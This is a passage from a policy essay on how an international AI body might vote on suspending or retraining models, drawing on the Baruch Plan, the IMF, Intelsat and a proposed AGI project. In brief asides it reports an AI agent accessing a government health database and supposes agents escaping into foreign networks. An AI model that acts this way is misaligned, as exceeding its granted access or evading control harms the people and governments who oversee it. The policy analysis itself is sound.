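This is a good reason to give great powers some protection, but not necessarily a veto over everything. The Soviet Union was prepared to let inspectors decide by majority. A more recent example is the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which assesses how well governments enforce its convention against bribery. According to IPS Journal, members approve each country's assessment by "consensus minus one", so a government cannot block criticism of itself by objecting alone. The United States, the United Kingdom and France all take part. An AI treaty could use the same rule for inspectors' findings. In the suspension case, the host could then still block the order, but it would need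 an ally to object as well to stop the council from declaring the model dangerous.

Governments presumably accept such a rule for assessments because a finding constrains them much less than an order does. The difficulty returns when the council wants to act on its inspectors' findings.

Defenders also argue that a veto stops a body from issuing orders that only a war could enforce. Suppose the council votes to suspend a model, and the country hosting it is a nuclear power that refuses to comply. The other members must either back down, which makes the next order easier to ignore, or try to force a nuclear power to obey. A veto spares them this choice because the host can block the order before the council issues it. The other members then learn of the host's opposition while they can still negotiate something it will accept.

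Wallace's argument weakens both this defence and Baruch's plan. If the veto cannot stop determined states from going to war, it offers limited protection against war. The commission's 1946 report also left open a way around the veto. Kihss wrote that a grave violation might give other states the right to defend themselves under the Charter, whatever the Council decided. In the February debate, the US delegate, Warren Austin, also argued for safeguards whose enforcement did not depend on the Council alone.

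Most penalties for a company that ignored an order to suspend a model would fall well short of war. Members could stop their own agencies from buying the company's services, or bar it from their markets. A treaty could therefore keep the veto for the use of force and let a majority decide on lesser measures. Baruch's proposal did not separate the two, so the Soviet government could not have given up its veto over mild penalties without also giving it up over the gravest ones. Defenders of a broader veto can fairly reply that economic penalties sometimes lead to military conflict, but so can the trade restrictions that governments already impose without asking any council.

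For AI, the strongest argument for a veto is that the body could misuse its authority. A body with correction authority could order a developer to retrain a model as well as to stop it. Suppose ten of the fifteen council members voted to have the host's model retrained to favour their companies or pass them information about the host's government. A corrigible model would accept the change, but a host with a veto could block the order. The Soviet Union feared that its opponents would control the atomic authority, and a government today could fear the same of a council with access to systems that its hospitals, banks and armed forces relied on.

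How serious this danger is depends on how the council's orders reach the model. If the host has to carry them out, it can refuse, so it already has an effective veto. If the council can instruct the model directly, it doesn't need the host's help or an army. A formal veto then protects the host from misuse, but the argument about war is much weaker, so defenders can't rely fully on both arguments for the same design.

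A veto would also protect only the few states that held one. A small country that depended on the same model could still lose access to it, or the council could order a change to the model that the country opposed. A veto would not prevent the host from misusing the model, and the host could veto any attempt by the council to intervene.

Narrower limits on the council's powers might protect more countries. For example, a majority could suspend a model for thirty days, but retraining it would need the host's consent and a published account of the changes. An independent court could cancel an order the evidence did not support. Rivals might still abuse a power to suspend, and thirty days without its best model could cost a country money or a military advantage. But the company could switch the model back on afterwards, whereas people might not notice for years that somebody had altered it to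 serve another government.

These arguments make a stronger case for a veto over the use of force and over changes to a model's behavior than for a veto over a short suspension. A great power might still demand a veto over all three, depending on how far it trusted the other members. In 1946, neither side trusted the other enough to accept the terms on offer.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

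On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France called the meeting as Council president. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

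Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to limit cooperation to sharing good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The position had not softened by November, when President Trump rejected "globalist regulation".

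The United States objected to the existence of a global regulator, and its statements did not suggest that a veto would change its position. Under the second premise, great powers will not join without a veto. American policy is consistent with this, but it suggests that a veto might not be enough to make them join. A government that hosts many of the leading developers and can regulate them itself may see little to gain from a council, even if it could block every decision.

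China took a different position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. These proposals are compatible with an international agency, but they do not show whether China would let other states stop a Chinese model over China's objection. China's membership of WAICO does not show this either, because WAICO has no power to stop models.

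The other permanent members also differed. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked for an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy, whose view may differ from his government's, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October that an atomic-style agency for AI was unlikely. He thought compliance with a comprehensive ban was practically impossible to check, because leading developers might keep their work secret and the technology spreads quickly into many other systems. This obstacle resembles the inspection problem of 1946 more than the dispute about the veto.

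Company leaders asked for more than the American government would accept, but their requests did not settle who could overrule a great power. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious accidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

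Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries made the most ambitious government proposal. IPS Journal describes its main elements as common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before a model's release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee the most advanced systems. The agency would set standards and coordinate a collective response when a system crossed a dangerous threshold. "Coordinate" could mean anything from arranging a conference call to ordering a shutdown, and the difference would matter to a great power. A body limited to the weaker role might not need a veto to attract members, but it would lack correction authority.

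The United States and China meanwhile began to deal with each other directly. Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue, which Washington announced as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

In talks between two governments, neither can commit the other without its consent, so each effectively has a veto. This does little harm to the planned channel for reporting AI incidents. If agents built on an American model escaped into Chinese networks, Washington could warn Beijing without anyone's permission. Such a channel might give officials the time and information to stop a dangerous system themselves, but it would not let either government stop a model that the other wanted to keep running.

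The veto also affects who will lead the UN's work on AI. António Guterres, who has pressed for international oversight, is stepping down as Secretary-General. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls his departure a critical moment for AI governance because his successor will have to carry forward the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that began under him. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and any permanent member can veto a candidate. A permanent member that dislikes global regulation of AI can therefore influence it through this choice, without vetoing a resolution on the subject.

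### Leaving the objectors out

If a great power will join only with a veto, the other states could found the body without that power. Chesterman and Hall favour starting an agency with a coalition of the willing, and the countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian proposal could become one. Its members would probably agree more often than the Security Council's members do because they would have chosen to join for similar reasons. They could also decide by majority vote, though outvoted members would then have less protection.

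Governments can set up international bodies quickly when they want to. IPS Journal cites the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the oil shock of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which governments created in 1989 to fight money laundering. The energy agency also shows the limits of partial membership. Its members can soften a shortage by releasing oil from their emergency stocks together, but they cannot order an outside producer to pump more.

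A treaty normally creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. Suppose that in the suspension case the host had never joined, and the other fourteen states voted unanimously to suspend its model. As with a General Assembly recommendation, they could stop using the model, but the host would have no duty to switch it off or admit the inspectors. Escaped agents could still attack computers in all fourteen countries.

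The same problem would have defeated a partial version of the Baruch Plan. Ten states approved the report and could have set up the Authority among themselves, but the United States would then have had to hand over its bombs while the Soviet Union went on building one. A coalition works better when its members host the dangerous activity themselves, or when each member gains from the rules even if outsiders ignore them. Shared tests for AI models benefit members in this second way, since a government that uses them learns whether a model is safe to buy. A promise to stop developing more powerful models might not benefit members if it only let a rival outside the coalition catch up.

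Outsiders sometimes follow rules they have not accepted. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere treat business with those countries more cautiously, which gives even non-members a reason to improve. An AI coalition could similarly ban the sale in member countries of any model its inspectors had not examined. A developer that wanted customers there might then admit the inspectors even if its own government had stayed out. The pressure would depend on the size of the coalition's market, and it would be weakest for a military model that nobody intended to sell.

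Great powers can also push back. Governments agreed through the OECD in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. IPS Journal reports that the effort unravelled after President Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States. The United States had supported that agreement at the start, so a coalition formed against its wishes could expect at least as much resistance. A great power that joins at the start may also leave after its government changes, whether or not it has a veto.

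Founders could start without some powers and hope that they join once the body has proved itself, as supporters of a coalition modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation, propose. Whether they join would depend partly on the rules chosen at the start. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They draw the lesson that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. A coalition of American allies would meet this objection if it later invited China to join under rules China had not helped to write, and so would a Chinese-led body that invited the United States. If the two powers ended up in separate bodies, inspectors from one body could not examine models in the other, and each council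 would have authority only where its leading member allowed it.

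## How voting rules change a body's power to act

Even if an AI treaty gave nobody a veto, its founders would have to decide how many members must agree before the council can act. A higher threshold would make it harder to order a suspension, while a lower one would leave each member more exposed to orders it opposed. Great powers would weigh that risk before joining.

### Rules for members with equal votes

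Under unanimity, every member must vote yes, so each member has a veto. Consensus is a softer version in which a proposal passes if no member formally objects. A simple majority is more than half the votes, or eight in a council of fifteen. A supermajority is a larger share, such as two-thirds, or ten of fifteen. The UN Security Council requires nine of fifteen votes, a mild supermajority, and Article 27 of the UN Charter also gives each of the five permanent members a veto.

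Founders can also divide the members into groups and require a majority in each, a rule known as concurrent majorities. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, uses a version of this. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, reports that the authority's council needs two-thirds of its members for most important decisions, and that a chamber representing one set of interests can block them. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes a proposal to let the UN General Assembly make binding law when the states in favour account for a majority of members, of world population and of financial contributions.

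An AI council could require its orders to win a majority of the states that host leading developers and a majority of the other states. With five hosts, no single host could block an order. But if only the United States and China counted as hosts, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

Formal voting rules matter even in bodies that rarely vote, because members usually know who would win. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, found a widespread and abrupt rise in consensus decision-making among 219 international organisations. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, point out that states expecting to lose a vote often see little value in forcing one, so a decision by consensus may only mean that its opponents expected to be outvoted.

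### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) imagine a person choosing how many members of a group must approve its decisions. The person expects some harm from decisions that others make against their wishes. This harm is greatest if any single member can act for the whole group, shrinks as more members have to agree, and disappears under unanimity because the person can block anything harmful. But reaching agreement takes more time and effort as the number who must agree grows. The best rule for that person minimizes the total of the expected harm and the time and effort spent reaching agreement.

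Bargaining becomes much harder as the number of votes required approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs nine votes out of fifteen and one member asks too much for its support, the sponsors can turn to another. If they need all fifteen, every member can hold out for large concessions, and the most stubborn will tend to get the most. Buchanan and Tullock count agreements that never happen among the losses from bargaining. For an AI council, those losses would include the damage done by a model it failed to stop in time.

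Blake and Payton describe a dispute within NATO in March 2011, when France and other states began bombing Libya. Turkey wanted NATO to control the campaign because Turkey could then restrain France. France wanted political control to stay outside NATO. NATO decides by consensus, so Turkey was able to block the alliance's military planning while the two governments argued.

The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* argues that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. Because it does, the book recommends stricter voting rules for decisions that could severely harm a member, such as taking away property, than for ordinary public services. An AI council could likewise require fewer votes for an inspection than for a suspension.

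Their reasoning works best when people don't know whether future decisions will help or hurt them. The United States and China already know that many of the models worth suspending would be theirs, and most other governments know that they would host none. Hosts would therefore tend to want a stricter voting rule than other members, even if a looser one worked better overall.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the same trade-off to states and conclude that every major voting system is unsatisfactory. They think this is mainly because it is hard to design a rule that allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests, and less because of how great powers behave. They argue that quadratic voting could in theory solve the problem. Members would buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought, so a state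 that cared intensely could outvote several that cared little. They accept that the system may be too unusual to adopt soon. It would also let a rich state that hosts a dangerous model buy votes to keep it running.

### What founders have chosen

Blake and Payton collected the original voting rules of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting, 35% required unanimity, and 20% gave members unequal numbers of votes.

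In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation is 48 percentage points more likely to use unanimity if its main purpose is security. Larger organisations are less likely to use it. For organisations that are neither security nor economic bodies and have no major power among their founders, the model predicts unanimity about half the time with five founding members, a quarter of the time with fifteen, and almost never with more than forty. A worldwide AI body would be both large and concerned with security, so its founders would have reasons both for and against requiring unanimity.

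These figures give some support to the premise that great powers will insist on a veto, since governments seem to want one most where their core interests are at stake. They do not show that the security bodies would have failed to form without a veto. Blake and Payton also recorded only the normal voting rule of each organisation's highest body, so the data leave out special rules for penalties or emergencies.

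A country that the others want as a member can secure a veto for everyone. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced the ore used to make aluminium. Australia wanted decisions to require unanimity, and the other founders agreed so that it would join.

### Coleman's measure

The sociologist James Coleman found a way to compare voting rules without guessing how members will vote. In Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, he considers every possible pattern of yes and no votes and works out in how many of them a proposal would pass. A body with n members has 2ⁿ patterns, so the formula, as Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting*, gives it, is:

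power to act = number of winning patterns ÷ 2ⁿ

A council of two members, such as the United States and China, has four possible patterns of yes and no votes. If it needs consensus, a proposal passes in only one of them, when both members vote yes, so the council's power to act is 25%.

A council of fifteen members can vote yes or no in 32,768 different patterns. Suppose it uses the Security Council's rule, under which a proposal needs nine yes votes, including those of all five veto-holders. At least four of the other ten members must then vote yes. Those ten can vote in 1,024 ways, of which 176 have three yes votes or fewer. The proposal therefore passes in 848 of the 32,768 patterns, or 2.6%. *Squaring the circle?* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) reports the same figure for the Security Council.

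Without the vetoes, a nine-vote rule has 9,949 winning patterns, or 30.4% of all possible patterns. A simple majority gives exactly 50%, because reversing every vote in a winning pattern produces a losing one. The last column of the table below applies to the suspension case, where the host is certain to vote no.

| Rule for fifteen members | Winning patterns | Power to act | Chance of passing against the host |
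|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 | 0.003% | 0% |
| Twelve votes | 576 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Nine votes, five vetoes (host has one) | 848 | 2.6% | 0% |
| Ten votes | 4,944 | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| Majorities of five great powers (including the host) and of the other ten | 6,176 | 18.8% | 11.8% |
| Nine votes, no veto | 9,949 | 30.4% | 21.2% |
| Eight votes (simple majority) | 16,384 | 50% | 39.5% |

By this measure, a council that needed twelve votes would find it harder to act than the Security Council does, although no member could block it alone. The number of vetoes also matters. If the council needed nine votes and only the United States and China held vetoes, its power to act would be 12.5%.

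Adding members can further reduce a body's power to act. Hosli and colleagues calculate that the Security Council's power to act was 2.8% before 1965, when it had eleven members and needed seven votes. An African Union proposal for 25 members, eleven of them with vetoes, would cut it to 0.05%. A council of 24 members without vetoes would have a power to act of 27%.

These percentages do not predict how often proposals will pass. They come from counting every voting pattern equally, as if each member independently tossed a fair coin. Leech defends this as a way to study the rule itself, since every member is free to vote either way. In practice, sponsors negotiate before a vote and often drop drafts they expect to lose, which helps explain why the Security Council passes far more than 2.6% of its drafts. The calculation also treats an abstention as a no, but a permanent member can abstain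 and let a resolution pass.

### What a great power would give up

Coleman also measured the power of individual members. A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning patterns in which it could defeat the proposal by changing its vote. Its power to initiate action is the share of losing patterns in which it could make the proposal pass by changing its vote.

When five members hold vetoes and nine votes are needed to act, each veto-holder's power to prevent action is 100%, but its power to initiate action is only 2.7%. If all five gave up their vetoes and the council still needed nine votes, each one's power to prevent action would fall to 30.2% and its power to initiate action would rise to 13.2%. Each would be less able to protect its own models and better able to get a rival's model stopped.

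Whether a government would accept this exchange depends on which it fears more, a rival's model or an order against its own. It would probably refuse if it were confident that its own developers were ahead, but might be more willing if it feared a rival's unsafe system and expected the rival to obey the council.

### The suspension case

Suppose the host is certain to vote no and the other fourteen members each decide their vote by a coin toss. If the host has a veto, the suspension cannot pass. Without vetoes, the chance that it passes is 21.2% if nine votes are needed and 39.5% if eight are enough.

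Taking away only the host's vote would achieve much less. If the other four permanent members kept their vetoes and the council still needed nine votes, a suspension would have a 3.9% chance of passing.

The coin-toss assumption leaves out the inspectors' evidence. Suppose that evidence is strong enough to give each of the other fourteen members an 80% chance of voting yes. With nine votes needed and no vetoes, the suspension passes about 96% of the time. If the host has a veto, the chance is still zero. Better inspections can therefore help a council without vetoes far more than one where the host has a veto.

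### Blocs and alliances

Members of a real council would not vote independently. In a council of three that needs unanimity, a proposal passes in one of the eight possible voting patterns, or 12.5%. If two members always vote together, only four patterns are possible, and a proposal passes in one of them, or 25%. If those two always vote against each other, no proposal can pass.

If two of the council's three members formed an alliance under a simple majority rule, the council's power to act would stay at 50%, but the allies would decide every vote and the third member would have no influence. A great power that expected to be the third member might refuse to join, even if the council's overall power to act looked reasonable.

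In the suspension case, suppose the host has three allies that always vote with it, while the other eleven members still vote by coin toss. The chance of suspension falls from 21.2% to 3.3% if nine votes are needed, and from 39.5% to 11.3% under a simple majority. With six such allies, the host could block any nine-vote majority, so it would have an effective veto for as long as they stayed loyal.

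Alliances can also help a council act. If the five permanent members of the Security Council always voted alike, its power to act would rise from 2.6% to 41.4%. Hosli and colleagues used votes in the UN General Assembly between 1946 and 2002 to estimate how closely the five agree. Britain, France and the United States tended to vote together and against the Soviet Union, later Russia. The effects of this agreement and opposition almost cancelled out, leaving the Council's power to act at 2.5%. But General Assembly votes mostly concern recommendations, and governments might divide differently over an order to switch off one of their own models.

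### When acting is too easy

A rule that makes it easier to stop a dangerous model also makes it easier to order something harmful, so a high power to act is not good in itself. Coleman's formula counts helpful and harmful orders alike. If eight votes could suspend an unsafe model, eight votes might also suspend a safe one that hospitals depended on.

Leech gives the example of a fire alarm, which any one person can set off. If any one of fifteen members could order a suspension, the council's power to act would be almost 100%. Such a rule makes sense for fire alarms because a false alarm usually does little harm. But a state that suspended a rival's model would suffer little of the harm itself and might gain from the delay. Buchanan and Tullock describe a similar problem in a town that spends too much on roads because any resident can order repairs at everyone's expense.

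Stricter voting rules reduce wrongful suspensions but let more dangerous models through. Suppose each of a council's fifteen members judges a model correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, and votes honestly. If suspending a model takes nine votes, the council would suspend about 87% of dangerous models and about 1.5% of safe ones. Giving five of the members a veto would cut suspensions of safe models to less than 0.1%, but the council would suspend only about 17% of dangerous ones.

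The calculation assumes that members vote based on the evidence. If they vote to gain a commercial or military advantage, a looser rule could produce many more wrongful suspensions, and the states with the most valuable models would have the most to lose.

### Would a great power obey?

Powerful states may defy decisions they voted against. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) build a model in which nobody can force a state to follow a collective decision, so states obey only if they gain more from continued cooperation than from breaking the rules. In this model, unanimity is the best rule in many circumstances, because a state that has agreed to a decision has less reason to defy it.

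Majority voting can still work among such states. A government may accept losing a vote because it expects to win others later and wants the organisation to survive. Maggi and Morelli find that majority voting suits organisations whose members tend to agree. By that finding, it would suit a coalition of like-minded states better than a council on which the United States and China would often be on opposite sides.

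*Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (2022) presents a later model that allows for large differences in countries' wealth and military power. Under some conditions, the best voting rule in this model closely resembles the Security Council's. Research described by the Aix-Marseille School of Economics explains why vetoes might help. States that might otherwise refuse to cooperate receive a veto, those that might break the agreement receive extra influence, and those that would comply anyway receive neither. This arrangement rewards states for being willing to walk away, but it may be necessary to keep them in the body.

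Founders can also reassure members by letting them leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more common where members could be outvoted than where decisions had to be unanimous. They see the right to leave mainly as insurance for weak states. In an AI treaty, that right would also let a powerful host lawfully escape later orders, unless the treaty required enough notice for a suspension to take effect first.

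Removing the formal veto may therefore achieve less than the percentages suggest, because a host that valued the model more than its membership in the body could ignore a lost vote and keep the model running.

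## Weighted voting: the IMF, Intelsat and proposals for AI

Under weighted voting, members cast different numbers of votes, usually according to how much they pay, how large their economies are or how much they use a shared service. A great power that refused to have just one vote among fifteen might find this more attractive. A member's power depends on the threshold for passing a decision as well as on its share of the votes. If the others can't reach the threshold without it, the member has a veto even if the treaty doesn't provide for one. A member with a smaller share can have votes that never change the result.

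### Shares of votes and shares of power

Suppose a council has three members with 45, 35 and 20 votes, and a proposal needs a simple majority of 51 votes to pass. Any two members can pass a proposal and no member can block one alone, so the member with 20 votes has as much power as the member with 45.

If a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, or 67, the two largest members can still pass it together with 80. No other pair can, since 45 and 20 make only 65. The smallest member's vote now never changes the result. Each of the other two has a blocking minority, which means enough votes to block a proposal but not to pass one alone.

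If the threshold rises to 85 votes, the two largest members' combined 80 votes are no longer enough, and all three members must agree. The smallest member, which had no power under the two-thirds rule, now has a veto, although it still holds 20% of the votes.

Founders choose weights in several ways. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors its members' economies, bases votes mainly on quotas, the sums that members contribute. The quotas are guided by a formula that, according to Forethought, combines the size of a country's economy, its payments to and from other countries, how much those flows vary, and its reserves. About 5% of the votes are split equally among all members. At ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor, votes follow contributions, so Europe has 45.6% and the other six members, including China, Russia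 and the United States, have 9.1% each. Sometimes governments simply bargain over the weights, as EU members did for the Treaty of Nice.

### The IMF's unwritten veto

The IMF needs 85% of the votes to amend its founding agreement or change its members' quotas. The United States has about 16.5%, so the other members cannot reach the threshold without it. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* points out that this effectively gives the United States a veto. No other country can block such a decision alone, although several can together. The United States has a similar position in the World Bank's main lending arm, where amendments also need 85% and where it held 16.05% of the votes in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page.

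The United States can also use this veto to keep its veto power. The other members could outvote it only if its share fell to 15% or less, and they would need 85% of the votes to reduce its share that far.

In 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled quotas and, according to the IMF, brought Brazil, China, India and Russia into its ten largest members. The reform did not take effect until 2016. Ranck and Smith, in *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, attribute much of the delay to a five-year struggle between the US administration, which supported the reform, and Congress, whose approval the IMF had to wait for.

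The next large increase has also stalled. In 2023 the governors agreed to raise every quota by half without changing any member's share of the votes. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. American consent would have taken the total past 85%. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) moved the deadline to 15 November 2026. A month before that date, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he was still seeking Congress's approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. Washington had little reason to oppose the reform, which left the American veto intact, but approval has still been delayed for years.

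Some members want to redistribute the votes as well. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) reports that Brazil has pressed for this, but that more powerful countries do not want to give up votes. Its example is Japan, whose share is slightly larger than China's. Other members are therefore also an obstacle to redistribution, though the United States could block it even if all of them agreed. Bessent wants any future change to follow a new formula.

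None of this has stopped the IMF from lending, because ordinary loans need only a majority of the votes cast and the executive board usually decides by consensus. The American veto mostly preserves the rules and the distribution of power. An AI body could work the same way, with a high threshold for amending the treaty and a lower one for suspending a model. If suspensions needed 85% of the votes, any member with more than 15% could block the suspension of its own models.

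The IMF offers mixed evidence on whether great powers insist on a veto. China belongs to it without one, but the IMF has no power to shut down anything in China. The Trump administration withdrew from 66 international bodies early in its second term but stayed in the IMF. GZERO Media suggests that the voting rules help make the IMF attractive to Washington. The United States also gets results there without voting, as when the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender under pressure from the administration. A large member could put similar pressure on an AI council by threatening to leave, whatever its share of the votes.

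### Intelsat's falling threshold

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, had a rule that made important decisions depend directly on its largest member, the United States. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone. But it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly. It negotiated mainly with European governments, and insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight.

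Intelsat's founders allocated votes by expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. The 1964 interim agreement, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61.0% of the votes, slightly more than the 60.1% that Forethought reports. The European members together had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%.

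Intelsat's members had to try for unanimity first. If they failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the United States could outvote everyone else combined. On fourteen important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. These included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the terms for admitting new members. The United States therefore needed 12.5% from its partners, and some of that had to come from Europe because Canada, Australia and Japan could not supply it all.

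For some of these matters, the required share of the vote fell if members had not agreed within 60 days. This rule covered the choice of satellite for global coverage, and budgets, contracts and launches in the system's early phases. After 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5% of the vote from its partners, the share that Canada, Australia and Japan together held.

| Decision | Votes needed | United States alone (61%) | United States with Canada, Australia and Japan (69.5%) | Everyone except the United States (39%) |
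|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | Majority of votes cast | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Fourteen important matters | 73.5% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Some of these, after 60 days | 69.5% | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The Europeans could use the 60 days to bargain, but after that they could not block a decision that all the other members supported. If the United States objected, waiting did not help the other members, because they had 39% of the votes and still needed 69.5%. Reducing the margin further could not have helped them either, because it was added to the largest member's own vote. Even with no margin, they would have needed 61%.

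The United States could also block a decision by staying away, since a meeting needed members with at least 69.5% of the votes to be present.

The founders protected the American majority as Intelsat grew. New members could take no more than 17% of the votes between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion, so the United States would keep just over 50%. But if newcomers had taken the full 17%, Europe's share would have fallen to about 25%, and the United States could have got the extra 12.5% it needed from the newcomers, without any European votes.

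Intelsat worked well despite the American veto. It made most decisions unanimously and achieved global coverage in 1969. But its largest member wanted the project to succeed, whereas the host of a suspended AI model would be trying to stop the council from acting.

### The 1973 cap

The European governments accepted the interim terms partly because they were temporary. The members expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power when they negotiated a permanent agreement. The United States gave up some later influence in return for a quick start and control over early choices, especially the type of satellite.

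The permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973, barred any member of the board of governors from casting more than 40% of the votes (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). If a governor's share was larger, the other governors divided the excess equally.

Even with its votes capped at 40%, the United States could have blocked important decisions alone, because they usually needed two-thirds of the votes. But the agreement also allowed a decision to pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of how the votes were divided. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule the United States, so it needed at least three others on its side to block a decision.

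An AI treaty could include the same alternative. In the suspension case, members might normally need two-thirds of the weighted votes to suspend the model, but could also do so if all but three members agreed. This would prevent the host from blocking the order alone, without letting a narrow majority of smaller states impose it. A great power would risk more under this rule than under Intelsat's, which governed a commercial satellite network. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so the United States could be outvoted without losing control of its military communications.

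The United States also accepted the cap at a time when it expected its technological lead to shrink. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to give up votes later in return for influence now.

### Chambers in the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority protects large interests without giving their governments extra votes. According to Forethought, its council has four chambers. Three have four members each: large consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, the largest investors in seabed mining, and exporters of such minerals. The fourth has 24 developing countries, including some with special interests, such as landlocked states.

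An important decision needs a two-thirds majority in the whole council and at least a tie in every chamber. Three investor states can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support, but one alone cannot. Decisions on how to distribute the benefits from mining must be unanimous.

Under the same tie rule, if an AI council had a chamber of four hosts, a host would need two of the other three to help it block a suspension. Governments would also argue about which countries counted as hosts, since a seat in a chamber of four carries much more weight than one in a chamber of 24.

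The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement that introduced the chambers, but the Senate did not approve it. Forethought's explanation that the United States stayed out of the Authority because it wanted weighted voting is therefore too simple. The case still shows that a voting rule designed to protect investors may not persuade the state that most wants protection to join.

### A 52% share for the United States

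In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill applies Intelsat's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. He proposes that a group of governments build AGI together. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project unless the project permitted it. MacAskill describes the plan as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

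The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries would have votes in proportion to their shares of ownership. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the project's rules would share 10%, even if they did not join. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would not get votes.

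A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. The project's power to act on these questions would still be 50% by Coleman's measure.

Major decisions would include what values to build into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. They would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). To reach two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need about 14.7% of the total from other members, and the other eight founders would have just enough to supply this if they all agreed. Any four founders could block a major decision, even if together they had only a few percent of the votes.

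The founders' test may matter more than the two-thirds threshold. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is enough to reach two-thirds alone. MacAskill includes the founders' test in his main proposal but omits it from the draft treaty in his appendix. Under that draft, with votes counted this way, the United States could make even major decisions without any other country.

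Suppose inspectors recommend suspending a model and the United States objects. The other members together have 48% of the vote, so they cannot reach a simple majority, let alone two-thirds, however many countries join. If suspension counted as an ordinary matter, the United States could also order a suspension over everyone else's objection. The other founders might still be able to stop the model physically, since MacAskill would give them access to kill switches.

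MacAskill's main reply is that the plan has to be acceptable to the US government. He thinks the most likely alternative is American domination of AI, through either a government project or private companies, so a project in which allies can block some decisions would be an improvement. He argues that the United States would also gain from shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could pressure it by threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment. He accepts that such threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

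This is a reasonable defence if the choice is between his project and an American monopoly. Five of the other founders would have to agree before the United States could build loyalty to itself into the AI or deploy a new model, which protects them from some of the worst abuses. But if the danger came from a model already in use, they would need American agreement to stop it, and the plan offers no voting procedure for cases where Washington is wrong.

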